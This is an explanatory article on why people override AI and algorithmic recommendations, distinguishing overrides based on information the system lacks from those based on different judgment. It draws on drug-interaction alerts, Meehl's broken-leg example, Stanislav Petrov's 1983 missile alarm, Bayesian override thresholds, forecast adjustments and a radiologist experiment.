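# Human overrides of AI recommendations: missing information or better judgment

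## What an override is and the two reasons for one

Many automated systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. Hospital software warns a doctor that two drugs interact, a cockpit alarm warns a crew of rising ground, and a risk score recommends that a judge release or detain a defendant. An override is a human decision that departs from a system's recommendation, warning or automatic action. Overrides are routine in medicine. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of medication alerts, depending on the study.

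Suppose two doctors each prescribe the same new drug to a patient whose chart lists an older drug that interacts badly with it. The hospital's software shows both doctors the same alert, and both dismiss it. One doctor has just heard from her patient that he stopped taking the older drug last week. The other has no information beyond the chart, which the software also has, but he thinks the alert overstates the risk.

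In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, an interview study of 327 patients, 39.4 percent had at least one prescription on their pharmacy list that was no longer current. Swedish pharmacies ran their alert software on such lists, and *Potential Drug-Related Problems in Pediatric Patients* gives the outdated entries as one reason for irrelevant alerts. A stopped drug can stay on a list because separate record systems don't automatically update each other. Physicians interviewed for *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* complained that when they stopped a drug in their own patient record, it wasn't automatically stopped in the prescription database, or vice versa.

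Many doctors also override alerts for the same reason as the doctor who disputes the risk. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists "benefit assessed to be greater than the risk" among the most common reasons for dismissing a drug-interaction alert. Another common reason is "clinically irrelevant", which either of the two doctors could have chosen.

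### Terms and symbols

Three symbols make the difference between the doctors exact.

- Inputs (X) are everything the system actually received for the case at the moment it made its recommendation.
- Outside information (U) means facts relevant to the outcome that the human had and the system did not receive.
- The outcome (Y) is what later turned out to be true. Recommendation and override are both scored against it.

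The notation follows *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which models the outcome as Y = f(X, U) + ε₁, where f is an unknown function and ε₁ is chance. The human's prediction is Ŷ = g(X, U) + ε₂, where g is a second function and ε₂ covers the human's own inconsistency. The system's only input is X.

X consists of the information that reached the system, whether or not it was true. In the example, X includes the entry "takes the older drug", which is a stale input because it was once correct but no longer is. The fact that the patient stopped taking the drug belongs to U, even if a clinic across town had recorded it in a database that the hospital's software does not read.

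In an information override, the person uses information the system lacks, as the first doctor does. A person who makes a judgment override has the same information as the system but weighs it differently. For example, a doctor may believe that the interaction harms fewer patients than the alert implies, or may accept the alert's estimate and still think the benefit is worth the risk. People also override for other reasons, such as lack of time or a clinic rule.

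Neither term implies that the human was right. The patient may misremember which drug he stopped, and a drug that the body clears slowly can still interact a week after the last dose. The doctor who thinks the alert's warning is too strong may be correct. Everyday descriptions of oversight tend not to separate the two reasons for an override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes an air traffic controller who overrides an AI recommendation as using "the controller's own judgment instead". That description would also cover a controller who overrides because a pilot has just radioed a change of plan, even though the controller and the system might reach the same conclusion if they had the same information.

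### Meehl's broken leg

The distinction predates AI recommendations. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts about people with forecasts from simple formulas. Recht (2025) retells the book's best-known example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table gives a 90 percent chance that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday, but an observer who knows that Glotz has broken his leg puts the chance near zero.

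Meehl conceded that the observer should depart from the table here, and that a clinician may notice unusual facts that nobody thought to build into a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, added that such facts could together cover a sizable share of cases because, although each may be rare, there are many different ones.

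Meehl held that claims to have seen a broken leg must be tested. Someone must count how often the observer is right when making such claims, and compare that with the formula's record on the same cases. The 1954 book ends on this point: "always the actuary will have the final word." Grove and Meehl explain that the example favors the observer because anyone can identify a leg in a cast with almost perfect accuracy, and everyone knows that a person in a cast is unlikely to go to the cinema. When a parole board makes an exception because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its connection with the outcome are uncertain.

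A meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing human and mechanical prediction, reported by Grove and Meehl, supports this caution. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and humans were clearly better in 8. In most of the studies, the humans had all the data the formula used and more. Grove and Meehl first conclude that people are not usually right when they depart from the formula. Human and formula score the same where they agree, so if the departures were usually right, humans would do better overall, and they don't.

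That reasoning applies to departures as a whole. It does not show that broken-leg claims in particular are bad, and Grove and Meehl say so a page later. Some disagreements, perhaps most, involve no fact that the formula lacks. In these cases, the clinician weighs the same facts as the formula, but poorly and inconsistently. These disagreements could outweigh a smaller number of good broken-leg calls.

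Suppose an observer overrides a formula in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. In 40 of the 200, she knows something the formula lacks, and she is right 30 times. In the other 160, she only weighs the shared facts differently, and she is right 64 times. Because the forecasts are yes-or-no, the formula is right whenever she is wrong. Her overrides therefore produce 94 correct forecasts, against 106 for the formula, so judging by that total, she should stop overriding. But if she gave up only the 160 judgment overrides, she would finish 20 correct forecasts ahead of the formula, whereas giving up only the 40 information overrides would leave her 32 behind.

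Grove and Meehl saw this possibility. If research supported it, they would teach clinicians that the equation usually predicts better than they do, and that they should override it only for a clear-cut broken leg. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

Recht objects to scoring predictions by their average success. Once everyone agrees to that standard, he argues, a rule built from past averages wins almost by definition. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that this score omits, and the person affected cares about their own case. Meehl's side can fairly reply that a patient facing an operation would not be pleased with a surgeon who refused to discuss success rates on the ground that every patient is unique. That reply addresses disagreements about what will happen, but it is weaker against a doctor who accepts the alert's estimate of harm and thinks the treatment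 is worth the risk, because counting outcomes cannot determine how much risk is worth taking.

### Why the reason decides the repair

Recht also gives the mathematics that distinguishes the two repairs. Everyone with identical inputs x forms one group, and q_x is the fraction of that group for whom the outcome occurs. A rule that receives only x must give the whole group the same prediction. The best prediction depends only on q_x and the scoring method. Under squared error, a common way to score probabilities, it is q_x.

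In the drug alert example, again with invented figures, a hundred patients have identical charts listing both drugs. Ten have stopped taking the older one and are in no danger from the combination. Of the 90 who still take it, 18 would come to harm. The best possible model on these inputs gives all hundred a risk of 18 percent. The real figures are 20 percent for the 90 and zero for the ten, but further training on the same charts cannot separate the two groups. A doctor can separate them by asking patients whether they still take the older drug. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) calls such patients "observationally indistinguishable". A physician who can reliably tell high risk from low among them must be using information that the record lacks.

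The hospital could fix the problem behind the first doctor's override by giving the system a new input or a more current one. Staff could confirm the medication list before the alert runs, or the hospital could connect the database where someone recorded the change. This works for facts that recur, such as stopped drugs. Nobody will build a data field for every possible broken leg, so the practical remedy for rare facts is to leave the human the authority to override.

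The second doctor's case is different because everything relevant is already in X. If the software estimates the risk for these charts at 40 percent and the true rate is 18, he is right that the estimate is too high, and developers can correct the model from records they already hold. If the software correctly estimates 18 percent and he believes the risk is 5, the model needs no change, but the doctor should see the figures. A judgment override is therefore a reason to check who is right, which requires Y.

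Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in a scheme for learning from clinicians' overrides. When the clinician has information the system lacks, such as a patient's admission, missing from the chart, that they aren't taking a medicine, the scheme would expand the system's description of the patient. When the clinician has the same information and disagrees, the scheme would update the reward model, which is trained on human choices to score actions. Developers can then tune a system toward the actions that score well. This approach treats the clinician's disagreement as worth learning from, whereas Grove and Meehl would first suspect the clinician of error. To avoid learning from poor overrides, Singh and colleagues give less weight to clinicians with less skill in the area and check the finished model against patients' outcomes.

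Using the wrong repair for an override can do harm. Overrides often end up in training data, the recorded cases from which developers fit a model. In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce what a human did in each recorded situation. If they use the first doctor's override this way, the record shows a chart listing both drugs and a dismissed alert, but not the reason for the dismissal. A model fitted to enough such cases will tend to drop the warning for every patient with that chart, including those who still take both drugs. A reward model trained on the same cases would score the dismissal too highly for those patients. The opposite mistake is less harmful but still wasteful, because a hospital that responds to the second doctor's override by collecting more data leaves the disputed estimate unchanged.

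The reason for overrides also affects how much authority the human should keep. Alur and colleagues argue that an organisation might combine experts' predictions with the algorithm's if the experts draw on information outside the algorithm's features. If the experts add nothing beyond those features, it might automate the task or limit their freedom to override. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which situation an organisation is in. In the paper's examples, one expert predicts from rough readings of both the features (X) and unrecorded information (U), and another from a rough reading of X only. An algorithm that uses X precisely can be more accurate than either expert. The first expert still adds information the algorithm cannot get, but the two experts are hard to tell apart from the data because nobody recorded U.

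Hospital logs often have the same gap. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* is a draft standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents. In it, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) warn that audit logs may show that something happened without showing why a human rejected or changed the output. Singh and colleagues concede that the type of an override is "not directly observed" and that they would have to infer it from patterns. If the log holds only the chart, the alert and the word "overridden", the two doctors' entries are identical. Adding the outcome may not help, because both patients may do well, one because he was no longer taking the older drug and the other because most patients who take both drugs come to no harm.

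## How to classify a single override

The two doctors' log entries look the same, but a reviewer who has good records or can still talk to the doctors can usually tell their overrides apart. The reviewer asks two questions about the fact each doctor gives as a reason.

- The system question: if the system had received the fact, would its recommendation have changed?
- The human question: if the human had lacked the fact, would they still have overridden?

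The system recommended r(X) from the inputs X it received and would have recommended r(X, u) if it had also received the fact u. The human chose h(X, u) and would have chosen h(X) without u. An override means that h(X, u) differs from r(X). The system question is whether r(X, u) also differs from r(X), and the human question is whether h(X) differs from r(X).

Giving the AI the missing information may change its recommendation without making it match the human's choice. Suppose a kidney test result would change the recommendation from a full dose to a half dose, but the doctor stopped the drug altogether. The test result then explains only part of the disagreement.

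### The four pairs of answers

The simplest case is the doctor whose patient had stopped taking the older drug. The alert would not have fired if that drug had been removed from the medication list, and the doctor would have followed the alert if her patient hadn't mentioned stopping the drug. That missing fact explains the whole disagreement, so this is an information override.

Suppose a doctor dismisses the alert and writes that the patient lives near the hospital. The alert's rule ignores distance, and this doctor dismisses the same alert for patients who live far away. Since distance affects neither the recommendation nor his decision, this is a judgment override, and his stated reason does not explain why he dismissed the alert.

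Sometimes the answer to both questions is yes. A doctor who has long thought the alert exaggerated may also know that today's patient stopped the older drug. Either reason alone would have led him to override the alert. Staff should correct the medication list, but the doctor will still disagree with the alert when the next patient takes both drugs. A good outcome for today's patient is not evidence for his view of the alert, because this patient was not taking the combination.

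The answer to both questions can also be no, when a fact changes the human's decision but would not change the recommendation. Suppose a doctor is about to follow the alert, but overrides it when her patient mentions that he took both drugs together for a month last year without trouble. The alert fires for any list with both drugs on it, so adding his history to the record would not stop it. Her override counts as an information override because it rests on outside information, but a new data field alone will not end the disagreement.

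The next step depends on why the recommendation stays the same. A simple rule may be unable to use the fact, in which case developers must decide whether to add it to the rule. A statistical model might use the fact but give a month without trouble less weight than the doctor does. The hospital can check which weighting is more accurate by looking at the outcomes of patients with the same history.

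If staff can re-run the system with the missing fact entered, they can directly test whether it would have changed the recommendation. They can't directly test whether the doctor would have overridden the system without that fact, because she can't forget what she has heard. If someone asks her later, she has to guess, and she may prefer the answer that makes her look careful. Her past behavior is better evidence. If she follows this alert for nearly every patient who reports no change in medication, this patient's remark about a change probably led her to override it. A colleague who sees only the system's inputs can also say what he would have done, but she might have decided differently.

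### A scheme with five types

Singh and colleagues propose five types of clinician override. "Context" corresponds to information overrides and "judgment" to judgment overrides, while the remaining three cover other reasons.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | What the override should update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Has information about the patient that the system lacks | The system's description of the patient | Patient says they are not taking a medicine, and the chart omits this |
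| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model | Internist rejects a drug because potassium is 5.6 |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; developers leave the case out of the preference data | No time to counsel the patient at this visit |
| Protocol | Must follow a clinic rule or standing order | The system's description of the clinic and its rules | Clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
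| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | A separate model of clinicians' skills | Nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to cardiology |

Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude proposed the scheme, which grew out of the company's work in a live clinical deployment. They report no validation but write that validation is under way and will appear separately.

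The added types are useful because a clinician can override a recommendation without thinking it is wrong for the patient. A reviewer can ask whether the clinician would want a colleague with more time or training to follow it. If so, the override is not evidence against the recommendation. Protocol overrides are closer to information overrides because a new input fixes both, though here the missing fact is about the clinic rather than the patient's health. Once the system receives the rule about cardiologists, it can recommend seeking approval.

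The action alone does not show which type of override it is. A nurse practitioner might refer a patient to cardiology because of a clinic rule, inexperience, or a considered view that this patient needs a specialist.

An experienced internist rejects an SGLT2 inhibitor, a heart failure drug, because the patient's potassium is high, at 5.6. The rejection alone does not show whether the system had received the potassium value. The example fits the judgment type only if it had.

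If the system had the reading of 5.6 and recommended the drug anyway, the override reflects a disagreement about what that reading means for this treatment, and the label is right. But the laboratory may have sent the result only to the internist's screen. If the system would have withdrawn its recommendation given the value, this is an information override, and the hospital should connect the laboratory feed to the system. If the system would still have recommended the drug, the hospital has both a missing input and a dispute about how much that input matters.

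The internist might write "potassium 5.6" in all of these situations. The chart may not help, because someone who opens it a month later will find the result there whether or not the system received it. To tell the cases apart, a reviewer needs an input snapshot, which is a stored copy of the inputs the system had when it made its recommendation.

### Hard cases

Suppose the potassium result was in the patient's file, but the model's only inputs are age, diagnoses and current prescriptions. This is an information override because the result was not part of X. The fix is to connect the model to data the hospital already has.

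Stale inputs are harder to notice than missing ones because the field is filled in. If the system received last week's potassium of 4.4 and the internist has this morning's 5.6, a check for missing data will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to ask the system question with the new value in place of the old one, because adding it alongside would give the system two contradictory readings. The internist can also be out of date, if she remembers yesterday's result and the system has received today's.

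A system can also receive an input and not use it. A model may give the potassium value a weight of zero, or a rule may not include it. The value is still part of X, so an override based on it is a judgment override. Sending the value again would not help. Developers need to examine why the system doesn't use it and whether it should.

Some cues are hard to put into words. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who sees a patient's physical presentation, which is hard to codify for a model. If she says only that the patient "looks unwell", the reviewer has no precise fact to add to the system's inputs or take away from hers. She may have noticed the patient's color or breathing, which would be outside information, or she may have formed her impression from the chart, which the system also received. The reviewer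 can ask what she could see or hear that wasn't in the system's inputs, and whether she had the same impression before she entered the room. If neither answer is clear, the right label is "unknown".

A person may also override a recommendation because their goals differ from those the system was built to serve. Rastogi and colleagues describe bankers who consider their relationships with clients as well as the risk of default. A banker who accepts the model's estimate of default and lends anyway has made a judgment override. Repayment records can't show whether the banker was right, because the disagreement is about what the loan is for. The bank has to decide whether client relationships should count. Some goals should not be built into the system. Singh and colleagues point out that clinics paid per visit can bring in more revenue by referring patients to cardiology.

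A related problem arises when developers train a system to predict a substitute for the outcome people care about. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need for care, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. A doctor who overrides such a tool may fully agree with its prediction of future costs. The hospital therefore has to choose the right outcome, Y, before anyone scores her override.

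Finally, the human may be wrong about what the system lacks. Suppose a model estimates a 12 percent risk of a complication, already doubled from 6 percent because the patient has kidney disease. The doctor believes the estimate leaves out the kidney disease, so she doubles the risk again to 24 percent and cancels the treatment. She would sincerely call this an information override, but the answer to both questions is no. Supplying the fact would change nothing because the system already had it, and without the fact she would have followed the recommendation. Because the fact was in X, this is a judgment override, based on counting the same fact twice. A display of the inputs behind the estimate would have let her catch the error. Pilots face the same problem when they assume that a warning doesn't account for something it already includes.

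### Stanislav Petrov and the missile alarm

One of the best-known overrides in history involves several of these difficulties. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command center near Moscow for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. A computer that processed the satellites' data reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability "highest" and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike".

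The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Petrov still told the command center above his that the alarm was false, and he was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that sunlight reflected off high clouds over a missile base in Montana reached the satellite's sensors and looked like a missile's exhaust.

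#### What Petrov had and the system did not

The computer's inputs were the satellite data. Petrov also had an understanding of American strategy. He expected any real attack to be massive, and the Arms Control Association quotes him as reasoning that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". This belief about an enemy's plans was less certain than a potassium reading, but it was relevant and was not in the satellite data.

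He also knew how new the system was. The Soviet military had accepted it for service only in December 1982, and Podvig reports that it was known to produce false alarms and that its reliability was still in question. A computer can rate an alert "highest" without any information about how often such ratings have been wrong. Petrov was well placed to doubt the rating because he normally worked in an analysis department and had written the instructions for the center's technical staff, according to Libak's (2004) interview with him for the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen*.

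The third item was the lack of confirmation from radar. In an Associated Press interview, carried in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), Petrov attributed his decision partly to the fact that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, could not confirm a launch. That was outside information, but it was weak evidence when he made up his mind, about five minutes into the alarm according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). Forden et al. put the warning time from radar at up to 15 minutes and from satellites at perhaps 30, so radar would have picked up real missiles only about 15 minutes after the satellites did. At five minutes, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real. Empty screens would have been strong evidence twenty minutes into the alarm.

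#### How he weighed what they shared

Petrov had access to the count of five launches, which was also in the system's data. The computer issued a more serious alert as it detected more launches, but Petrov doubted the alert because there were so few. His outside knowledge of strategy explains the difference. He also told the BBC that the alert's strength and clarity made him suspicious, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure one could do so under those circumstances. In this case, he was interpreting the system's own output differently from how its designers intended.

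The missing missile trail is harder to classify. Operators could view the picture from the satellites' sensors, where a real launch appeared as a bright, growing tail, and they saw none that night. Libak presents this as Petrov's most serious reason for doubt. Podvig describes the picture as coming from the satellites' own sensors, so the algorithm may have processed the same signals. If it did, the operators drew a different conclusion from the same input, and this part of the override was a judgment. If the picture held details that never reached the algorithm, the missing trail was outside information. We would need a record of exactly what the algorithm received to tell which it was.

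Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 in several interviews. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, H₁ the harm from dismissing a real attack, and H₂ the harm from confirming a false one. Dismissing the alarm is better when p × H₁ is less than (1 − p) × H₂. At even odds the probabilities cancel, so the choice depends only on which mistake would do more harm.

Petrov's accounts conflict on whether he made that comparison. In TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), based on a 2015 interview, he says he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. He told the Associated Press, also in 2015, that he had no time to think about that and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. If the first account is right, someone with the same beliefs but a greater fear of missing an attack could have confirmed the alarm. If the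 second is right, the override was a judgment about evidence.

#### Answering the two questions

A computer with a rule that real attacks are massive would probably not have labeled five launches a "missile strike", so on strategy the answer to the system question is likely yes. But the same rule could also lead the system to discount a real but limited launch. The answer to the human question is less clear. If Petrov thought the odds of an attack were even when he knew about strategy, he would have thought an attack more likely than not without that knowledge. He might then have confirmed the alarm, unless dread of causing a war would have stopped him anyway. The most defensible label is an information override, though he also used some judgment in reading the evidence and possibly in weighing the consequences.

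A log from that night might have made Petrov's reasons clearer. Libak reports that the commission investigating the alarm reprimanded him for failing to make the required log entries. He then kept silent about the event for ten years. His known reasons come from later interviews, and they vary. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the small number of missiles as his main reason, while he told GBH that he had acted more on gut feeling than on logic. He may have responded to a cue he could never name.

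The rules also limited Petrov's use of what he knew. He told the BBC that radar operators reported no missiles to him, but that protocol required him to base the decision on the computer's readouts. According to a post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers, not humans, made the assessment. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it, so Petrov was not the last safeguard, although popular accounts suggest he was. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching missiles, and Podvig considers the danger of the incident "somewhat exaggerated".

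The repairs that followed gave the system information it had lacked in 1983 and changed how it processed the signals it was already receiving. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup in 1984, so that at least one of two viewing angles on the American missile fields would always be free of reflections. Engineers also modified the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

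## When extra information justifies an override, and how well people use it

Petrov had information the computer lacked, but such information does not always justify an override. It can be true and relevant and still be too weak to overturn the recommendation. How strong it has to be depends on the system's confidence level and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How strong a fact must be

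A model estimates an 80 percent chance of pneumonia from a patient's chest X-ray alone. The doctor, who prescribes antibiotics whenever the chance is above 50 percent, also knows that the patient has no cough.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds: the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 80 percent is odds of 4. To include a new fact u, the doctor multiplies the system's odds by a likelihood ratio, L:

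P(Y = 1 | X, u) / P(Y = 0 | X, u) = [P(Y = 1 | X) / P(Y = 0 | X)] × L

L = P(u | Y = 1, X) / P(u | Y = 0, X)

Here Y = 1 means the patient has pneumonia. L compares how common the fact is in patients with and without pneumonia who have the same inputs X.

A 50 percent chance is odds of 1, so L must be below one quarter to bring the odds of 4 under the threshold. This means a missing cough must be more than four times as common without pneumonia as with it. Among patients with such X-rays, if 10 percent of those with pneumonia and 30 percent of those without it have no cough, L is one third. The odds fall to 4/3, a 57 percent chance, and she should still prescribe. A second fact with a ratio of one half would lower the chance to 40 percent, provided it isn't just another sign of whatever explains the missing cough.

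As in Petrov's case, the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a pneumonia is four times as bad as giving an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 20 percent. She then needs much stronger evidence to withhold the drug.

| System's probability | Odds | L needed to override, 50 percent threshold | L needed to override, 20 percent threshold |
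|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.5 | below 2/3 | below 1/6 |
| 80 percent | 4 | below 1/4 | below 1/16 |
| 90 percent | 9 | below 1/9 | below 1/36 |
| 99 percent | 99 | below 1/99 | below 1/396 |

These figures assume that the system's percentages are accurate. If only 65 of every 100 patients rated at 80 percent have pneumonia, the true starting odds are 1.86, and at the 50 percent threshold any L below 0.54 justifies an override. But a doctor who overrides because the model overestimates the risk is making a judgment override.

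The observer also has to be right about the fact. In Meehl's example, the table gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, and a broken leg reduces it to almost nothing. Suppose one person in a thousand has a leg in a cast, and an observer wrongly reports a cast for one in a thousand of everyone else. About half of her reports are then false, and the people she reports have a 45 percent chance of going, so overriding the table is barely justified. If she makes that mistake twice as often, the chance is 60 percent and she should have followed the table. Few people would misidentify a cast that often, but a parole board could easily be wrong that often about whether a prisoner has changed. The rarer real change is, the lower the board's rate of false reports must be to justify an override.

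### Evidence the system has already counted

L counts only patients with the same inputs, which is easy to forget. Suppose a model estimates a 20 percent chance of internal bleeding from a patient's blood tests, including haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen and gives blood its color. The doctor thinks the patient looks pale. With a 50 percent threshold, she needs an L above 4 to override the model.

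Pallor is largely a visible effect of low haemoglobin, and the model already has the haemoglobin result. Among patients with the same result, pallor might be only 1.2 times as common in those who are bleeding, which would put the chance of bleeding at 23 percent. Among all patients, pallor might be five times as common in those who are bleeding. A clinician who used that ratio would put the chance at 56 percent and override the model by mistake.

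The doctor in the kidney disease example double-counted a fact that the system already had. Double counting is harder to catch with pallor, because pallor is absent from X. A reviewer would be right to label this an information override, even though pallor adds almost nothing to the blood test result. It would add more if the blood sample were six hours old, since it could then be a sign of bleeding that began after the test.

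*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when people routinely make this error, known as correlation neglect. In the model, the human and the AI draw on a common pool of sources, and an overlap coefficient gives the share of the AI's information that the human already has. The human treats the two sets of information as independent. The net effect of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the human's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly.

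When overlap is low, the advice helps even a person who makes this error. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so an organisation does better to withhold it until the AI improves. At high overlap, it is always best to let either the human or the AI decide alone. As the AI improves, letting it decide alone eventually becomes the best option in all three cases, but this result depends on people never learning to use the advice better.

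*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that organisations can use to estimate how much a fact could improve decisions beyond what the system's estimate allows. Analysts fit two predictors of the outcome, one using only the system's estimate and the other using both the estimate and the fact. They then work out the best decisions each predictor allows and compare the payoffs. For example, if a patient's pallor adds nothing once haemoglobin is known, the payoffs will be about equal. To test this, analysts need records of whether each patient was pale.

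A person's extra information can also overlap with the model's even when it isn't among the model's listed inputs. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) warns that a model may base its diagnosis partly on clinical context inferred from the image, rather than on direct visual signs of disease. A radiologist who adjusts the result for the patient's history may be adding information the model has already inferred.

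### Experts with more data than the formula

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full meta-analysis that Grove and Meehl had described in 1996. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The clinicians' extra data evidently did not make up for the way they combined it.

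This evidence compares complete sets of human predictions with a formula's predictions. It doesn't show how well clinicians would do if they started from the formula's answer and changed it only for a good reason. Criminal justice agencies come closer to that arrangement. Staff score a person's risk of reoffending with a standard questionnaire, and may then move the person to a higher or lower risk level.

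Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, examined staff overrides of risk levels from the LS/CMI, a widely known questionnaire. Parent (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, a later study of the version for young people, cites the 2018 paper among those showing that risk levels predict reoffending less accurately after staff overrides than the original scores do.

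Meehl asked for this kind of count, and it went against the people who claimed to see broken legs. There are two reasons for caution. Staff may supervise someone more closely after moving them to a higher level, and if the supervision prevents a crime, the override will look like an error. The result also pools every override, so it could hide good broken-leg calls among a larger number of poor overrides based on judgment.

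### Large and small adjustments to sales forecasts

Outside information has a better record in commercial forecasting. In many companies, software forecasts demand for each product and planners then adjust the forecasts, ostensibly to allow for exceptional circumstances. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that these adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies they studied. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

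This is probably because planners make larger adjustments when they have stronger reasons. A planner who hears that a major customer is leaving will make a large cut. A small change may only be a reaction to last month's sales, which the software already has. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a report on excessive adjustment in four large companies, Fildes and Goodwin describe forecasters who spend hours trying to explain the latest twist in every sales graph. They ask whether accuracy would suffer if forecasters made half as many adjustments. Planners at one organisation had adjusted 91 percent of the forecasts examined, and it is unlikely that so many of its products faced exceptional circumstances.

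The direction of an adjustment mattered as well as its size. Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and were more often in the wrong direction. They interpreted this as a bias toward optimism. A planner can have accurate information about a coming promotion and still overestimate its effect.

People may also misuse good information because they have a poor rule for combining it with the algorithm's answer. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested the idea that people form their own forecast and then average it with the algorithm's, using nearly the same weight every time:

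final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

Averaging with a constant w gives a planner's forecast the same weight whether or not she has information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, she knows that a local festival will add 40, so her own forecast is 140. With equal weights she settles on 120, which includes only half of the festival's effect, when she should have used the full 140. For the second, she has no special knowledge but roughly guesses 80, so she settles on 90 when she should have kept the algorithm's 100.

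In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. The bias toward constant weights raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25 percent. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and toward departing from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34 percent. These percentages may not apply to experienced planners. The approach in the third experiment is close to what Grove and Meehl wanted to teach clinicians in 1996.

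### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of outside information, with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, received only the image, and the radiologists knew this.

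In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The researchers scored every reading against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They focused on two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates an average of 4.0 percent closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI's predictions produced no significant average improvement, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3 percent, so they hadn't ignored the AI. The history contained information the image did not, but the specialists had read it too, so some of its measured benefit could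 come from both groups reacting to the same notes.

The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted a formula for how radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds with AI = b × log L(AI) + d × log odds without AI

L(AI) is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. A radiologist who combined the sources perfectly would calculate L(AI) given what she had already seen in the image, and would have b, the weight on the AI's prediction, and d, the weight on her own view, both equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

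The second error can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain finding. She sees a faint patch and puts the chance at 40 percent, and then the AI shows 30 percent. The AI has processed the same patch, so if it usually gives 60 percent when such a patch is real, its 30 percent should bring her estimate below 40. But if she compares it only with the base rate of 10 percent, it looks like further evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With the weights from the experiment, she raises her estimate to about 50 percent.

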